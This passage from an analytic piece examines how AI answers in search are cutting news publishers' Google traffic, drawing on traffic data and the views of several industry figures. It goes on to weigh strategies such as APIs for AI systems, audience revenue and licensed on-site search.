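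People who say the traffic has gone tend to exaggerate. VandeHei (2026), in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links*, described a "total collapse" and wrote that Google had basically stopped sending people to websites, including Axios, the news company he co-founded. Chartbeat's figures show a fall of 40% in a year, which is terrible but leaves more than half. Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic*, cited data showing that American visits to top news sites fell 30%, from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026. However, the starting month included a presidential election, when news sites are unusually busy.

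Chinnappa's claim is more careful. *We don't want to sleepwalk into this* (Veseling and Arnould, 2026) reports a webinar in which he said that technology companies used to crawl news sites in exchange for traffic, but that this exchange had broken down. That can be true even if Google still sends publishers millions of readers, as long as those readers no longer make up for what it takes. Buttle himself calls the exchange "substantially degraded". The two mainly disagree about urgency, and the traffic figures support moving quickly. If search visits keep falling at the latest rate reported by Chartbeat, a publisher would have 36% of its present search visits left after two years, the length of a Google contract.

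Chinnappa wants publishers to use the time to build products for AI systems, such as the shared API. Buttle told the Reuters Institute that publishers should offer more "inherently human content", including analysis, opinion and recognisable presenters, and perhaps less plain reporting of events. The AOP's traffic data gives this some support, since opinion pieces and interviews held up best. But straight reporting still brought in most of the search visits, so a newspaper that cut it back now would give up readers it still has.

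Ludovic Blecher, who used to run Google's innovation fund for news, argues in *Stop blaming Big Tech. Start rebuilding journalism* (2026) that publishers should build their businesses around income from their audiences. He thinks payment for AI training would be fair, but that fighting for it is a dead end. His advice suits the Financial Times but is harder for a publisher like Reach to follow, because few people in Britain pay for online news and many of those who do already subscribe to another publisher.

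Free newspapers could try to keep more of their readers' searches on their own sites. Prorata supplies a search box that answers readers' questions from licensed articles, and the Reuters Institute reported that more than 150 titles had installed it. The box carries advertising, and publishers whose articles contributed to an answer share half the income. A reader of the Kent newspaper could ask there whether the hosepipe ban covered paddling pools, without returning to Google. But the newspaper first needs readers who come directly to its site, and many local titles still get most of their new readers through search. The publisher could use Google's fee to attract readers in other ways, such as through newsletters and apps, if it doesn't need all the money to cover this year's losses.
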